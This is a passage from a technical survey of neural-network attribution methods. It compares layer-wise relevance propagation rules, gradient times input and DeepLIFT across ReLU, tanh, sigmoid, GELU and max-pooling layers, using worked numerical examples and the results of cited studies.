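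Their experiments include a version that penalises gradient times input maps instead. On MNIST digits with misleading background pixels, this version reached 94.9% accuracy with an 18-layer network, against 96.7% to 98.3% for the three new LRP versions. The gap was much wider on photographs of 120 dog breeds, where a number in the background of each training image revealed the breed. With a 50-layer network, and with the numbers removed from the test images, the gradient times input version scored 0.55 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. The LRP versions scored 0.80 to 0.91. On X-rays from hospitals outside the training data, penalising gradient times input gave an F1 score of 0.32, worse than the 0.55 of a classifier with no penalty, while the LRP versions reached 0.72 to 0.77.

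The pattern fits the claim that the noise grows with depth, although the harder tasks also used larger images. But the experiments compare the maps as training penalties. A smoother map is easier to optimise, but it does not necessarily describe an already trained network more accurately.

### A shallow network with epsilon at 0.1

Even a large epsilon may have little effect in a shallower network. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* tests attribution methods on the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that weather scientists use as a standard example of chaos. A network with three hidden layers of ReLU neurons takes the system's three variables and forecasts their values a short time ahead almost perfectly.

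With an epsilon of 0.1 at every layer, the LRP maps resemble those from gradient times input. Over 500 states of the system, each with three inputs and three outputs, the paper reports a correlation between the two methods of 0.95 for signed scores and 0.90 for absolute values. One would expect this close agreement because only three hidden layers compound the damping. However, correlation is a lenient test because shrinking all the scores by the same factor does not change it. If every hidden neuron had a pre-activation of 1, the three hidden layers would remove a quarter of each score, but the correlation would still be exactly 1.

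The paper also tests an LRP rule that keeps only positive contributions. Its attributions have a correlation with gradient times input of only 0.68 with signs and 0.50 without. In the paper's maps, this rule replaces the epsilon rule only at the penultimate layer. If the correlations come from the same set-up, changing the rule at that one layer affected the attributions far more than using an epsilon of 0.1 at every layer.

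### Rules that separate positive from negative contributions

The alpha-beta rule, which Bach and colleagues proposed along with the epsilon rule, divides a neuron's relevance in two steps. It first separates the positive weighted inputs from the negative ones, then normalises each group by its own total:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \left( \alpha\, \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_k z_{kj}^+} - \beta\, \frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_k z_{kj}^-} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1.$$

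Here $z_{ij}^+$ is the weighted input $x_i w_{ij}$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and $z_{ij}^-$ is the size of the weighted input if it is negative and 0 otherwise. Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ gives the z-plus rule, which drops the negative contributions altogether. The gamma rule is gentler. It keeps all the contributions but increases the positive weights by a factor of $1 + \gamma$ before dividing the relevance:

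$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i\,(w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_k x_k\,(w_{kj} + \gamma w_{kj}^+)}\, R_j .$$

The LRP-$\gamma$ rule is the same as LRP-0 when $\gamma = 0$. If the inputs to the neuron are non-negative, as they are after a ReLU, the rule approaches the z-plus rule as $\gamma$ grows.

Take the first hidden neuron of the bias-free network at the input (2, 1). Its weighted inputs are 4 and −1, and it has a relevance of 3 to pass on:

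| Rule | Share of $x_1$ | Share of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 4 | −1 |
| Gamma, $\gamma = 0.25$ | 3.75 | −0.75 |
| Gamma, $\gamma = 1$ | 3.43 | −0.43 |
| Z-plus ($\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$) | 3 | 0 |
| $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | 6 | −3 |
| $\alpha = 5$, $\beta = 4$ | 15 | −12 |

Every row sums to 3, so conservation does not favour any of them.

None of the rows below the first can come from a modified gradient of the kind Ancona and colleagues describe. Any factor $g(z_j)$ multiplies both contributions to the neuron equally, so the two shares must stay in the ratio of 4 to −1. LRP-0 and epsilon-LRP satisfy this because they divide every contribution by the same denominator. The other rules multiply positive and negative contributions by different numbers, which amounts to changing the linear layer's weights as well as the activation function's slope. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026)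 also notes that Ancona and colleagues' unification leaves out the alpha-beta rule.

If every contribution to a neuron is positive, however, the z-plus and gamma rules give the same shares as LRP-0. In this case, the second fraction in the alpha-beta rule with $\beta > 0$ becomes 0/0. Common implementations add epsilon to both denominators, which makes this fraction 0, so the neuron passes on $\alpha$ times its relevance. The constraint $\alpha - \beta = 1$ therefore keeps the total constant only at neurons with both positive and negative contributions. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) notes that without this constraint the rule multiplies the total by a constant other than 1 at each layer, while most LRP rules, including gamma, preserve the total.

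*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* says that the epsilon and gamma rules both reduce to something like gradient times input on ReLU networks, and both reach a correlation of 0.95. By the paper's formula, though, the gamma rule reduces to this only as gamma goes to zero. The paper expresses caution about rules that favour positive contributions in weather and climate models, where a forecast reflects a balance of competing processes, but suggests that they may suit finding what drives an extreme event such as a heatwave.

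Bassi and colleagues use z-plus for a different purpose. For one of their classifiers, a single heatmap explains all the class scores, so positive relevance from one class can cancel negative relevance from another and hide the background's influence. A z-plus map has no negative relevance, so this cancellation can't happen. They penalise it alongside the epsilon-LRP map because z-plus alone would miss evidence against a class.

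### Which methods become insensitive to later layers

Dropping the negative contributions makes a deep network's attribution map nearly independent of what the last layers compute. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, found this problem in many methods that modify backpropagation. On VGG-16, the z-plus maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph were almost indistinguishable.

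Passing relevance down through one layer multiplies a vector of relevances by a matrix, and under z-plus that matrix has no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix, apart from special cases such as matrices with orthogonal columns. A rank-1 matrix turns every vector into a multiple of one fixed vector, so the layers above can change the heatmap's strength or overall sign but not its pattern.

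A small example shows how quickly this happens. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes two thirds of its relevance to the neuron directly below and one third to the other. If all the relevance starts on the left neuron in one run and on the right neuron in another, the cosine similarity between the two relevance vectors is 0 at the start, 0.8 after one layer, 0.976 after two and 0.997 after three. By then the relevance is split almost evenly in both runs, so the result barely depends on which neuron it started on.

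Sixt and colleagues run this experiment on real networks, using a measure they introduce called cosine similarity convergence. They replace the relevances at a late layer with two random vectors, propagate both down to the input with the method's own rules, and record how closely the two results align at each layer. A value of 1 means the layers above no longer affect the pattern. They tested VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with 200 ImageNet images and five random vectors per image, and also tested a small six-layer network.

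Except for LRP-0 and DeepLIFT, every method reached a median similarity of at least 0.99 on these networks, with one partial exception. The methods that converged fall into several groups:

- Deep Taylor decomposition, excitation backpropagation and LRP with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ all use the z-plus rule. On the small network, the LRP version already came within a millionth of 1.
- LRP with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ converged too, although it keeps some negative relevance. With $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 4$ it converged less on VGG-16 but still considerably on ResNet-50, and its maps were noisy.
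- PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which estimate the signal direction from data, also converged. For PatternAttribution the evidence is mostly empirical, since Sixt and colleagues could not prove that it must.
- Guided backpropagation, Deconv and RectGrad discard part of the gradient on the way down. They fail by a related but different mechanism.

The methods divided the same way in two further tests. In one, Sixt and colleagues compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, using an image similarity measure on which identical images score 1. The converging methods scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. In the other, the researchers replaced the network's weights with random ones, starting from the last layer. The converging methods kept producing similar maps even after the randomisation reached the convolutional layers.

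LRP-0 was not affected because on these networks it is gradient times input. Its matrices contain the network's own weights, including the negative ones, so the theorem does not apply. Sixt and colleagues class LRP-0 with the gradient methods rather than the modified ones. The theorem does not cover epsilon-LRP either, because its factors shrink the weights' influence without changing any signs.

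For a similar reason, DeepLIFT did not converge. In its Linear rule, a negative weight moves relevance between the positive and negative parts. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, DeepLIFT converged as well. Under Rescale, the two parts sum to a backward step that uses the signed weights, as in Proposition 2.

Practitioners often combine rules, for instance LRP-0 for the final dense layers and an alpha-beta rule for the convolutional layers below. Sarpong and Commey report that such combinations give maps that are empirically more faithful to the model than those from any single rule. Sixt and colleagues find that on VGG-16 the combined maps respond to the later layers, but only coarsely, because the dense layers make whole regions brighter or dimmer without changing the detail within them. On ResNet-50, whose convolutional layers feed a single dense layer through an average,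 the combination did not solve the problem.

Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people had noticed the flaw because the standard test images contain only one kind of object, so a map that ignores the class still highlights the right object. They add that the flaw may be harmless where local detail is enough, as in detecting Alzheimer's disease from brain scans.

### The case for the other rules

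The normalisation that separates these rules from gradient times input also keeps their scores from becoming very large. For the earlier neuron with a relevance of 3 and contributions of 2 and −1.99, LRP-0 gives shares of 600 and −597, the z-plus rule gives 3 and 0, and the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ gives 6 and −3. Each fraction in the alpha-beta rule lies between 0 and 1, even when the positive and negative contributions nearly cancel.

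Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) prove this in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*. They write LRP as a product of modified gradient matrices, a broader construction than that of Ancona and colleagues because it allows changes to the linear layers. Under the alpha-beta rule, their bound on the size of the scores depends on $\beta$ and the number of layers but not on the weights, whereas their bounds for gradients and epsilon-LRP grow with the weights. When people average heatmaps over altered copies of an image, a smaller bound guarantees that fewer copies are enough. The alpha-beta bound is loose, however. For ten layers and $\beta = 1$, it allows the positive scores to add up to about 520,000 times the output.

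Binder and colleagues also measured faithfulness by removing parts of 1,000 ImageNet images, starting with the highest-scoring. The supplement to *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* reports that the results got worse on three networks, including ResNet-50, when beta was too high or gamma too low. A low gamma brings the rule close to LRP-0, so moving away from gradient times input improved the results on this test. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026), which treats LRP-0 as simply another name for gradient times input, tests a rule that sets alpha and beta separately for each neuron according to how active it is. With this rule, the network kept its predicted class for 47% of photographs when only the top-scoring 10% of pixels stayed sharp on a blurred background, compared with 41% when alpha was fixed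 at 1 and beta at 0.

These results do not contradict those of Sixt and colleagues. Removing or keeping pixels tests whether a map finds the parts of the image that matter to the network. On a photograph of a single object, a map can do that without distinguishing between classes. To explain why the network chose "cat" over "dog", a map must also distinguish between the two classes.

*Playing the Network Backward* describes both kinds of rule together. It treats the backward pass as a game in which two players start at the output and move down through the neurons, and the turn passes to the opponent whenever a move crosses a negative weight. Gradients and the alpha-beta rule are the results of two different games. In the gradient's game, the odds of each move from an active neuron depend only on the weights, while in the alpha-beta game the players also take the activations into account.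 Epsilon adds the option to stop at a neuron, in which case the route ends and the relevance it carried is lost.

The framework can also be used to compare the routes themselves. When the weights of later layers were random, the distribution of routes differed clearly from the trained network's, even in cases where the heatmaps still looked alike. This suggests that the routes can contain information about the later layers that is lost only when they are summed to produce the map. A user who sees only the map would still miss that information.

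The claim that LRP equals gradient times input therefore applies to LRP-0, and to epsilon-LRP when epsilon is small compared with the activations, but not to LRP rules in general. A heatmap labelled "LRP" may be gradient times input, or it may be a z-plus map that would look the same for a different class. A reader needs to know the rule and the epsilon used at each layer to tell which it is.

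## Networks with tanh, sigmoid, softplus or GELU activations

Epsilon-LRP matches gradient times input on ReLU networks because the ratio $f(z)/z$ equals the slope $f'(z)$ at every neuron. Very few other activation functions have this property. Epsilon-LRP and DeepLIFT Rescale match under a weaker condition, which tanh and GELU meet but sigmoid and softplus do not.

Many current models are not pure ReLU networks. GELU and SiLU are smooth functions similar to the ReLU, and *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) calls smooth activations the norm in modern architectures. Four of the six image models it tests use GELU or SiLU, and another combines ReLUs with smooth attention blocks.

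### Which functions preserve the equalities

To find every function whose slope equals its output-to-input ratio, differentiate the ratio:

$$\frac{d}{dz}\,\frac{f(z)}{z} = \frac{1}{z}\left(f'(z) - \frac{f(z)}{z}\right).$$

If the slope and the ratio are equal everywhere on one side of zero, the right-hand side is zero there, so the ratio is constant. A continuous function that meets the condition on both sides must therefore be a straight line through the origin on each side:

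$$f(z) = \begin{cases} a z & z > 0 \\ b z & z \leq 0. \end{cases}$$

The ReLU has $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, and the identity function has $a = b = 1$. The leaky ReLU has a small positive $b$, and the PReLU learns $b$ during training. Hesse and colleagues prove that these functions are positively homogeneous. Gradient times input is therefore complete, as well as equal to LRP, on networks that use them without biases.

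A bend anywhere other than zero breaks the equality, as the capped ReLU showed. Hard tanh, another piecewise linear function, returns $z$ between −1 and 1 and is flat outside that range. At $z = 2$ its output is 1, so the ratio of output to input is 0.5, but its slope is 0. LRP and gradient times input agree on a hard tanh network only when no neuron that affects the output is on a flat part. The review *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) repeats the loose "piecewise linear" condition from 2016, although its two examples, ReLU and leaky ReLU, both meet the correct condition.

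In a network without biases, LRP equals DeepLIFT with a zero reference as long as $f(0) = 0$, which is true of tanh, hard tanh, GELU and SiLU. With biases, all three methods can differ at the same neuron. If a tanh neuron has a bias of 1 and its inputs add 1, the pre-activation goes from 1 at the reference to 2. The factors are then 0.071 for gradient times input, 0.202 for Rescale and 0.482 for LRP.

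### How far the factors differ

| Activation | $z$ | Derivative | LRP factor $f(z)/z$ | Rescale factor from $\bar{z} = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, $b = 0.01$ | −2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Hard tanh | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tanh | 2 | 0.071 | 0.482 | 0.482 |
| GELU | 1 | 1.083 | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| GELU | −1 | −0.083 | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| Sigmoid | 0.01 | 0.250 | 50.2 | 0.250 |
| Softplus | 0.01 | 0.502 | 69.8 | 0.501 |

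At $z = 2$ the tanh curve is almost flat, so its derivative is small. LRP and Rescale use the average slope over the whole rise from 0 to 0.96, which is nearly seven times as large. This can change the sign of a score. Take a network with two tanh neurons and no biases:

$$F(x) = \tanh(3x_1 - x_2) + \tanh(-x_1 + 1.5x_2).$$

At $x = (1, 1)$ the pre-activations are 2 and 0.5, and the output is 1.426.

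| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | −0.574 | 1.109 | 0.535 |
| LRP, and DeepLIFT Rescale with a zero reference | 0.522 | 0.904 | 1.426 |

Raising $x_1$ slightly lowers the output, because the first neuron can hardly rise any further while the second one falls. The negative score describes this small change. Setting $x_1$ to zero also lowers the output, from 1.43 to 0.14, which fits the positive score. On a ReLU network, bias terms would account for any difference between the gradient times input total and the output. This network has no biases, so they can't explain why the total is 0.535 when the output is 1.426.

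GELU and SiLU multiply their input by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input:

$$\mathrm{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. LRP's factor is the gate. The derivative has a second term because the gate also changes with $z$. For GELU, the derivative is $\Phi(z) + z\varphi(z)$, where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. It differs from LRP's factor most at $z = \pm 1$, by 0.24, and by only 0.013 at $z = 3$. A GELU neuron whose input is far from zero therefore behaves much like a ReLU. Below about −0.75, GELU slopes downward, so its derivative is negative while LRP's factor stays positive.

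The second term also breaks completeness. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) works this out for a single SiLU. At an input of 1, the output is 0.731 but gradient times input gives 0.928. For finite inputs, the two are equal only at zero. Treating the gate as a constant in the backward pass restores completeness and gives LRP's factor, $f(z)/z$. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) likewise multiplies the backward signal by the gate alone, with a temperature that makes the gate softer or sharper. At a temperature of 1, its factor for GELU and SiLU is again $f(z)/z$, which LRP methods for language models also use.

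### Why sigmoid and softplus make LRP unstable

At $z = 0$, the sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, equals 0.5 and softplus, $\ln(1 + e^z)$, equals about 0.69. Dividing these values by a pre-activation near zero gives a very large factor with the same sign as the pre-activation.

A pre-activation near zero is harmless in a tanh, GELU or SiLU neuron because the output is also near zero, so the neuron contributes almost nothing to the next layer and has almost no relevance to pass on. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) uses this argument to show that LRP needs no stabiliser at GELU and SiLU layers. A sigmoid neuron with a pre-activation near zero outputs about 0.5, so it can receive substantial relevance, which LRP then divides among input contributions that nearly cancel.

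If a network's output is the activation of a sigmoid neuron whose two inputs contribute 2 and −1.99, the output is 0.5025, but LRP gives the inputs scores of 100.5 and −100. Gradient times input and Rescale with a zero reference both give about 0.5 and −0.5. If the second contribution changes to −2.01, the output falls by only 0.005, but both LRP scores change sign, to −99.5 and 100.

The stabiliser limits the sigmoid's factor, but with an epsilon of 0.0001 the factor can still reach 5,000. That epsilon is the default in the attribution software that accompanies the work of Ancona and colleagues, according to the copy of its README on the software index ecosyste.ms. The README recommends epsilon-LRP only with ReLU or tanh. Their TensorFlow override adds epsilon without matching its sign to that of $z$, so the denominator is zero at $z = -0.0001$ and the factor grows without bound near that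 point.

The instability depends partly on how the network is parameterized. If we subtract 0.5 from every sigmoid's output and adjust the next layer's biases to compensate, the network still computes the same function, and gradient times input and Rescale give the same scores as before. However, LRP's factor at $z = 0.01$ falls from about 50 to 0.25, because the shifted curve passes through the origin. The next layer's biases now absorb the relevance that previously went to the constant 0.5.

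Recurrent networks often use sigmoids as gates, which control how much of another signal passes. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) applies epsilon-LRP to such networks by treating the gates as weights, which receive no relevance.

A sigmoid used only at the output causes fewer problems, because every path passes through it and each method therefore multiplies all its attributions by a single factor. Suppose a ReLU network has a score of 3 before the sigmoid and attributions of 4 and −1 for that score. For the probability, the attributions are 0.18 and −0.05 with gradient times input, 0.60 and −0.15 with Rescale from a reference of zero, and 1.27 and −0.32 with LRP. The ratio between the two features stays the same. But if the score before the sigmoid is negative, LRP's factor is also negative, and every attribution changes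 sign.

Explaining the score before the sigmoid avoids this, and Shrikumar and colleagues recommend it for DeepLIFT as well. Their example is $\sigma(x_1 + x_2)$ with a zero reference. With inputs of 100 and 0, the first input gets a score of 0.5. If the second input is also 100, the first input's score halves to 0.25, because the sigmoid can rise by only 0.5 and two inputs now share that rise. Before the sigmoid, the first input's score is 100 in both cases.

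### The Sensitivity-n experiment

Ancona and colleagues wanted to measure how these differences affect attributions on trained networks without judging heatmaps by eye, because people tend to prefer maps that match their expectations, even if another map reflects the network's behaviour more closely.

An example with a sigmoid network led to the paper's test. For a handwritten zero, integrated gradients highlighted the empty space in the middle of the digit. Occlusion-1, which sets one feature at a time to zero and records the fall in the output, did not. When pixels were removed in the order each method ranked them, Occlusion-1's top pixels had the larger effect at first, but after about 20 pixels integrated gradients had found the more influential ones. The paper attributes this to Occlusion-1 measuring each pixel alone, while integrated gradients better captures the combined effect of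 many pixels.

Sensitivity-n makes this comparison systematic. An attribution method satisfies it if, for every group $S$ of $n$ features, the scores in the group add up to the fall in the output when all of them become zero:

$$\sum_{i \in S} R_i = F(x) - F(x_{[x_S = 0]}).$$

If $n$ is the total number of features, Sensitivity-$n$ is completeness with a zero reference. Occlusion-1 satisfies Sensitivity-1 by definition. For intermediate values of $n$, the experiment measured how closely each method satisfied Sensitivity-$n$. It used 100 random groups of features for each input and group size, and measured the Pearson correlation between the summed scores and the fall in the output. Group sizes ranged from one feature to about 80% of all features, and the correlations were averaged over 1,000 inputs per dataset.

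| Data | Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Fully connected, two hidden layers of 512 neurons | 97.9–98.1% |
| MNIST digits | Convolutional | 98.6–99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 colour images | Convolutional | 80.5% |
| ImageNet photographs | Inception V3, already trained | 95.9% |
| IMDB film reviews | Fully connected, one hidden layer of 250 neurons | 87.3% |
| IMDB film reviews | LSTM, a gated recurrent network, with 64 units | 87.3% |

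Ancona and colleagues trained each MNIST network in four versions, with ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and softplus. The versions were about equally accurate, so differences between them are unlikely to come from poor training. For the reviews, the team added up the scores of the 32 embedding values that represent each word in the network.

Epsilon-LRP matched gradient times input on the ReLU networks but failed on the sigmoid and softplus networks. In the example heatmaps, its scores concentrated on a few pixels. Ancona and colleagues suspected that very large factors near zero caused this, and the two-input sigmoid neuron above behaves the same way.

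DeepLIFT Rescale closely tracked integrated gradients, except on the LSTM. An LSTM multiplies activations, so Rescale in this form loses completeness, and Ancona and colleagues advise against using it there. On the fully connected network trained on the same reviews, all the methods agreed, with the highest possible correlation at almost every group size. This network was shallow and had become nearly linear, so each word contributed about the same amount regardless of its context.

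On the fully connected tanh network, gradient times input came closer to Occlusion-1 than the other gradient-based methods. Occlusion-1 equals a feature's value times the average gradient with respect to that feature as it moves from zero to that value, with the other features fixed. The gradient apparently changed little over that range on this network. In all the experiments, Occlusion-1's correlation fell steadily as the groups of features grew. Ancona and colleagues therefore recommend it for finding the few most important features, and integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP for capturing how features act together.

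None of the gradient-based methods did well on Inception V3, where they often got the sign of a feature's effect wrong. These methods can therefore look more reliable on a small, smooth network than they are on a large one.

A later comparison suggests that changing the activation function does little to improve gradient times input. *Respect the model* (2024) trained a ResNet-50 on small colour images with each of six activation functions, including ReLU and GELU, and scored each attribution method's fidelity to the model, where higher is better. Gradient times input scored between −0.024 and −0.004, and integrated gradients between −0.008 and 0.015.

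### Proposition 4: no set of scores fits every group

The results for Occlusion-1 and integrated gradients reflect a limit on all such methods, which assign one number to each feature and so cannot represent an effect that depends on two features together. Ancona and colleagues state in Proposition 4 that the methods they compare satisfy Sensitivity-n for every $n$ if and only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task.

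In the tanh network above, setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 1.28, and setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it by 1.19. Sensitivity-1 therefore requires scores of 1.28 and 1.19, which add up to about 2.5. But setting both inputs to zero lowers the output by only 1.43, so these scores violate Sensitivity-2.

The "only if" half of the proposition is slightly too strong. Its proof assumes that every non-linear model has two features that interact, meaning that their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. No set of scores can capture such an interaction, but some non-linear models, such as $x_1^2 + x_2^2$, have none. At (1, 2), removing the first feature lowers this model's output by 1, removing the second lowers it by 4, and removing both lowers it by 5. Occlusion-1, integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT with a zero reference all give scores of 1 and 4, which satisfy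 Sensitivity-n for both group sizes. Only gradient times input fails, with scores of 2 and 8.

With interactions, the problem gets worse as the number of features grows. The product $x_1 x_2 x_3$ is 1 at (1, 1, 1) and falls to 0 if any group of features is set to zero. To match these drops, each score would have to be 1, but the three scores would also have to sum to 1. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) studies the smallest total error any scores can achieve over all such deletions and conjectures that, for products like this one, it grows exponentially with the number of features. The same product is easy to explain if the test starts from zero and restores features instead. The output stays at 0 until every feature is restored, so scores of zero are wrong for only one group. But for a sum of two products, the paper conjectures that the error of this test also grows exponentially.

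### What replacing inputs with zeros cannot show

Sensitivity-n measures what happens when features are set to zero, which may not be the same as removing them. Ancona and colleagues scaled the digit images so that the background is −1 and a pen stroke is 1. Zero is therefore mid-grey, and "removing" a background pixel adds a grey dot. The networks were not trained on digits with scattered grey dots, so part of the change in output may occur because the image is unfamiliar.

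Replacing features with zero may also favour integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which used zero as their neutral reference value in these experiments. Their success does not show that zero was the right reference. Sarpong and Commey cite a case in which changing the reference for integrated gradients from zero to an average input changed the sign of most features' attributions, for the same model and input. They do not count this as an error, because the two sets of attributions compare the input with different references.

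Correlation does not depend on scale, so the test would also give gradient times input the same score as the other methods on the bias-free squared-ReLU network. Gradient times input attributes 20 and 14 to the inputs, while the other methods attribute 10 and 7, and only 10 and 7 add up to the output.

On large images, the test barely distinguishes between methods. A hundred random groups of one pixel cover at most 13% of a 784-pixel MNIST digit, and far less of a photograph. *Restricting the Flow* (2020) ran the test on ResNet-50 and VGG-16 and found that, with single pixels, every method's correlation stayed in the lowest tenth of the scale. Using tiles of 8 by 8 pixels raised the correlations to about 0.3. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) similarly proposes dividing the image into segments and removing random sets of them.

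Even exact completeness does not guarantee that the scores are useful. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients, can fail to improve on random guessing when people use them to infer how a model behaves. A method is linear if its scores for a sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model. The result holds for any moderately rich class of models, including neural networks, and covers tasks such as detecting whether a model relies on a misleading feature. Bilodeau and colleagues also find that when such a task is clearly defined, running the model many times on altered inputs can work better than many complex attribution methods.

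## Networks with max pooling and batch normalisation

LRP still equals gradient times input when a ReLU network includes max pooling or batch normalisation, as long as LRP counts the batch normalisation shift as a bias. DeepLIFT has several rules for max pooling, and they can give different scores.

A max-pooling layer divides each map of activations into small windows, often 2 by 2, and passes on only the largest value in each. Taking the maximum is nonlinear and involves several inputs, so max pooling needs a separate argument from the one for linear layers and single-input activation functions.

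### LRP and the winning input

In each window one position holds the largest value. For small changes to the input, the layer just copies that position, so its derivative is 1 for the winner and 0 for the others. LRP usually follows the same route and passes all the relevance of the pooled value $y$ to the winner $x_w$. If $R_y = y\,\partial F/\partial y$ holds above the layer, then

$$R_w = R_y = y\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial y} = x_w\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_w},$$

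because $y = x_w$. The induction from the output downward therefore continues through the layer. If windows overlap and one position wins several of them, both methods add up what it receives.

Both 2016 proofs assume this rule. Shrikumar and colleagues quote a description of LRP in which the backward signal returns to the location recorded in the forward pass, and they call the match with gradient times input trivial. Kindermans and colleagues leave out the paths that max pooling blocks.

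LRP and gradient times input give different attributions when LRP spreads relevance over the whole pooling window. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* describes an option that does this by treating max pooling as average pooling in the backward pass, because the usual rule produces many zeros. In a window with the values 3 and 1, LRP-0 would then give three quarters of the relevance to the first input and one quarter to the second, whereas gradient times input gives all of it to the first.

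Max pooling also preserves positive homogeneity, since doubling every value in a window doubles the largest one. Gradient times input is therefore complete on bias-free ReLU networks with max pooling. AlexNet and VGG16, which Hesse and colleagues trained without biases, both contain max-pooling layers.

### DeepLIFT's rules for a maximum

The 2017 DeepLIFT paper gives no rule for pooling, as Ancona and colleagues point out. The 2016 version did. Shrikumar and colleagues gave the winner the whole change in the output, which makes its multiplier

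$$m = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x_w},$$

and gave the other inputs a multiplier of zero. Ancona and colleagues instead keep the ordinary gradient, as the public DeepLIFT code did when they consulted it in September 2017.

The ordinary gradient and the 2016 rule agree if the same input $x_w$ is largest at both the reference and the actual point, because then $\Delta y = \Delta x_w$ and the multiplier is 1. They can differ if different inputs are largest at the two points. For example, $\max(x_1, x_2)$ rises by 1, from 2 to 3, between a reference of (0, 2) and an actual point of (3, 1). The ordinary gradient multiplies the input differences, 3 and −1, by 1 and 0. This gives scores of 3 and 0, which add up to three times the actual change. The 2016 rule uses a multiplier of ⅓ for $x_1$ and gives scores of 1 and 0.

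A network can also compute this maximum with ReLUs, provided the inputs are not negative:

$$\max(x_1, x_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)\big].$$

The three pre-activations are −2, 2 and 2 at the reference and 2, −2 and 4 at the input, so their Rescale factors are ½, ½ and 1. Each input therefore has a multiplier of ½, and the scores are 1.5 and −0.5. They sum to 1, like those of the 2016 rule, but here the second input's score is negative.

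Each answer has some justification. The second input fell from 2 to 1, which lowers the maximum by 1 if the first input is still at 0 but has no effect if the first input is already at 3. The ReLU version gives the average of these two effects, −0.5.

The 2016 paper has a second rule, meant for maxout units, that agrees with the ReLU version. Maxout units output the largest of several weighted sums. The rule averages each input's weight in whichever sum is largest at each point on the straight line from the reference to the input. On the line from (0, 2) to (3, 1), $x_2$ is larger for the first half and $x_1$ for the second, so both multipliers are ½. A maximum is a maxout unit whose weighted sums are $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the paper's two rules give different scores for the same function.

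The 2016 max rule has two other weaknesses. Its formula gives the whole change to every input that ties for the maximum, so the scores of tied inputs can sum to twice the change. It can also assign the change to an implausible input when the output falls. If we swap the two points, so that the reference is (3, 1) and the input is (0, 2), the maximum falls from 3 to 2 because $x_1$ fell. The rule gives $x_1$ a score of 0 and $x_2$ a score of −1, although $x_2$ rose.

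With a zero reference and no biases, all values in the reference pass are zero, so the largest input to a max-pooling unit changes by the same amount as the unit's output. All three approaches then give the inputs (3, 1) scores of 3 and 0. DeepLIFT therefore still matches epsilon-LRP and gradient times input on a bias-free ReLU network with max pooling, whichever approach is used.

Even with biases, an all-zero reference image limits the disagreement. A convolution applies the same weights and bias everywhere, so each first-layer map has the same reference value at every position. The position with the maximum value for the actual input is therefore tied for the maximum at the reference, and its multiplier under the 2016 rule is 1. In deeper layers this can fail near the borders, where padding changes the values. A shuffled DNA sequence does not limit the disagreement in this way, because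 its reference activations vary from position to position.

### Pooling in current packages

PyHealth applies the Rescale multiplier only to elementwise activation functions and uses ordinary gradients for everything else. Ancona and colleagues also use the ordinary gradient at max-pooling layers. The example at (3, 1) shows that, with this gradient, max pooling is an exception to their statement that DeepLIFT satisfies completeness on networks without multiplications.

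The source code of Captum contains a more careful rule. If the pooled value rises, the current winner receives the rise. If it falls, the input that won at the reference receives the fall. For an elementwise maximum of two tensors, however, Captum uses a different rule, which changes the inputs one at a time and averages over the two possible orders. The same function can thus receive different scores within one library:

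| Rule for $\max(x_1, x_2)$ | (3, 1), reference (0, 2) | (0, 2), reference (3, 1) | (3, 1), reference (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual change in output | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Ordinary gradient | 3, 0 | 0, 1 | 3, 0 |
| 2016 DeepLIFT rule | 1, 0 | 0, −1 | 3, 0 |
| Rescale on the ReLU version | 1.5, −0.5 | −1.5, 0.5 | 3, 0 |
| Captum, max pooling | 1, 0 | −1, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Captum, elementwise maximum | 1.5, −0.5 | −1.5, 0.5 | 2.5, 0.5 |

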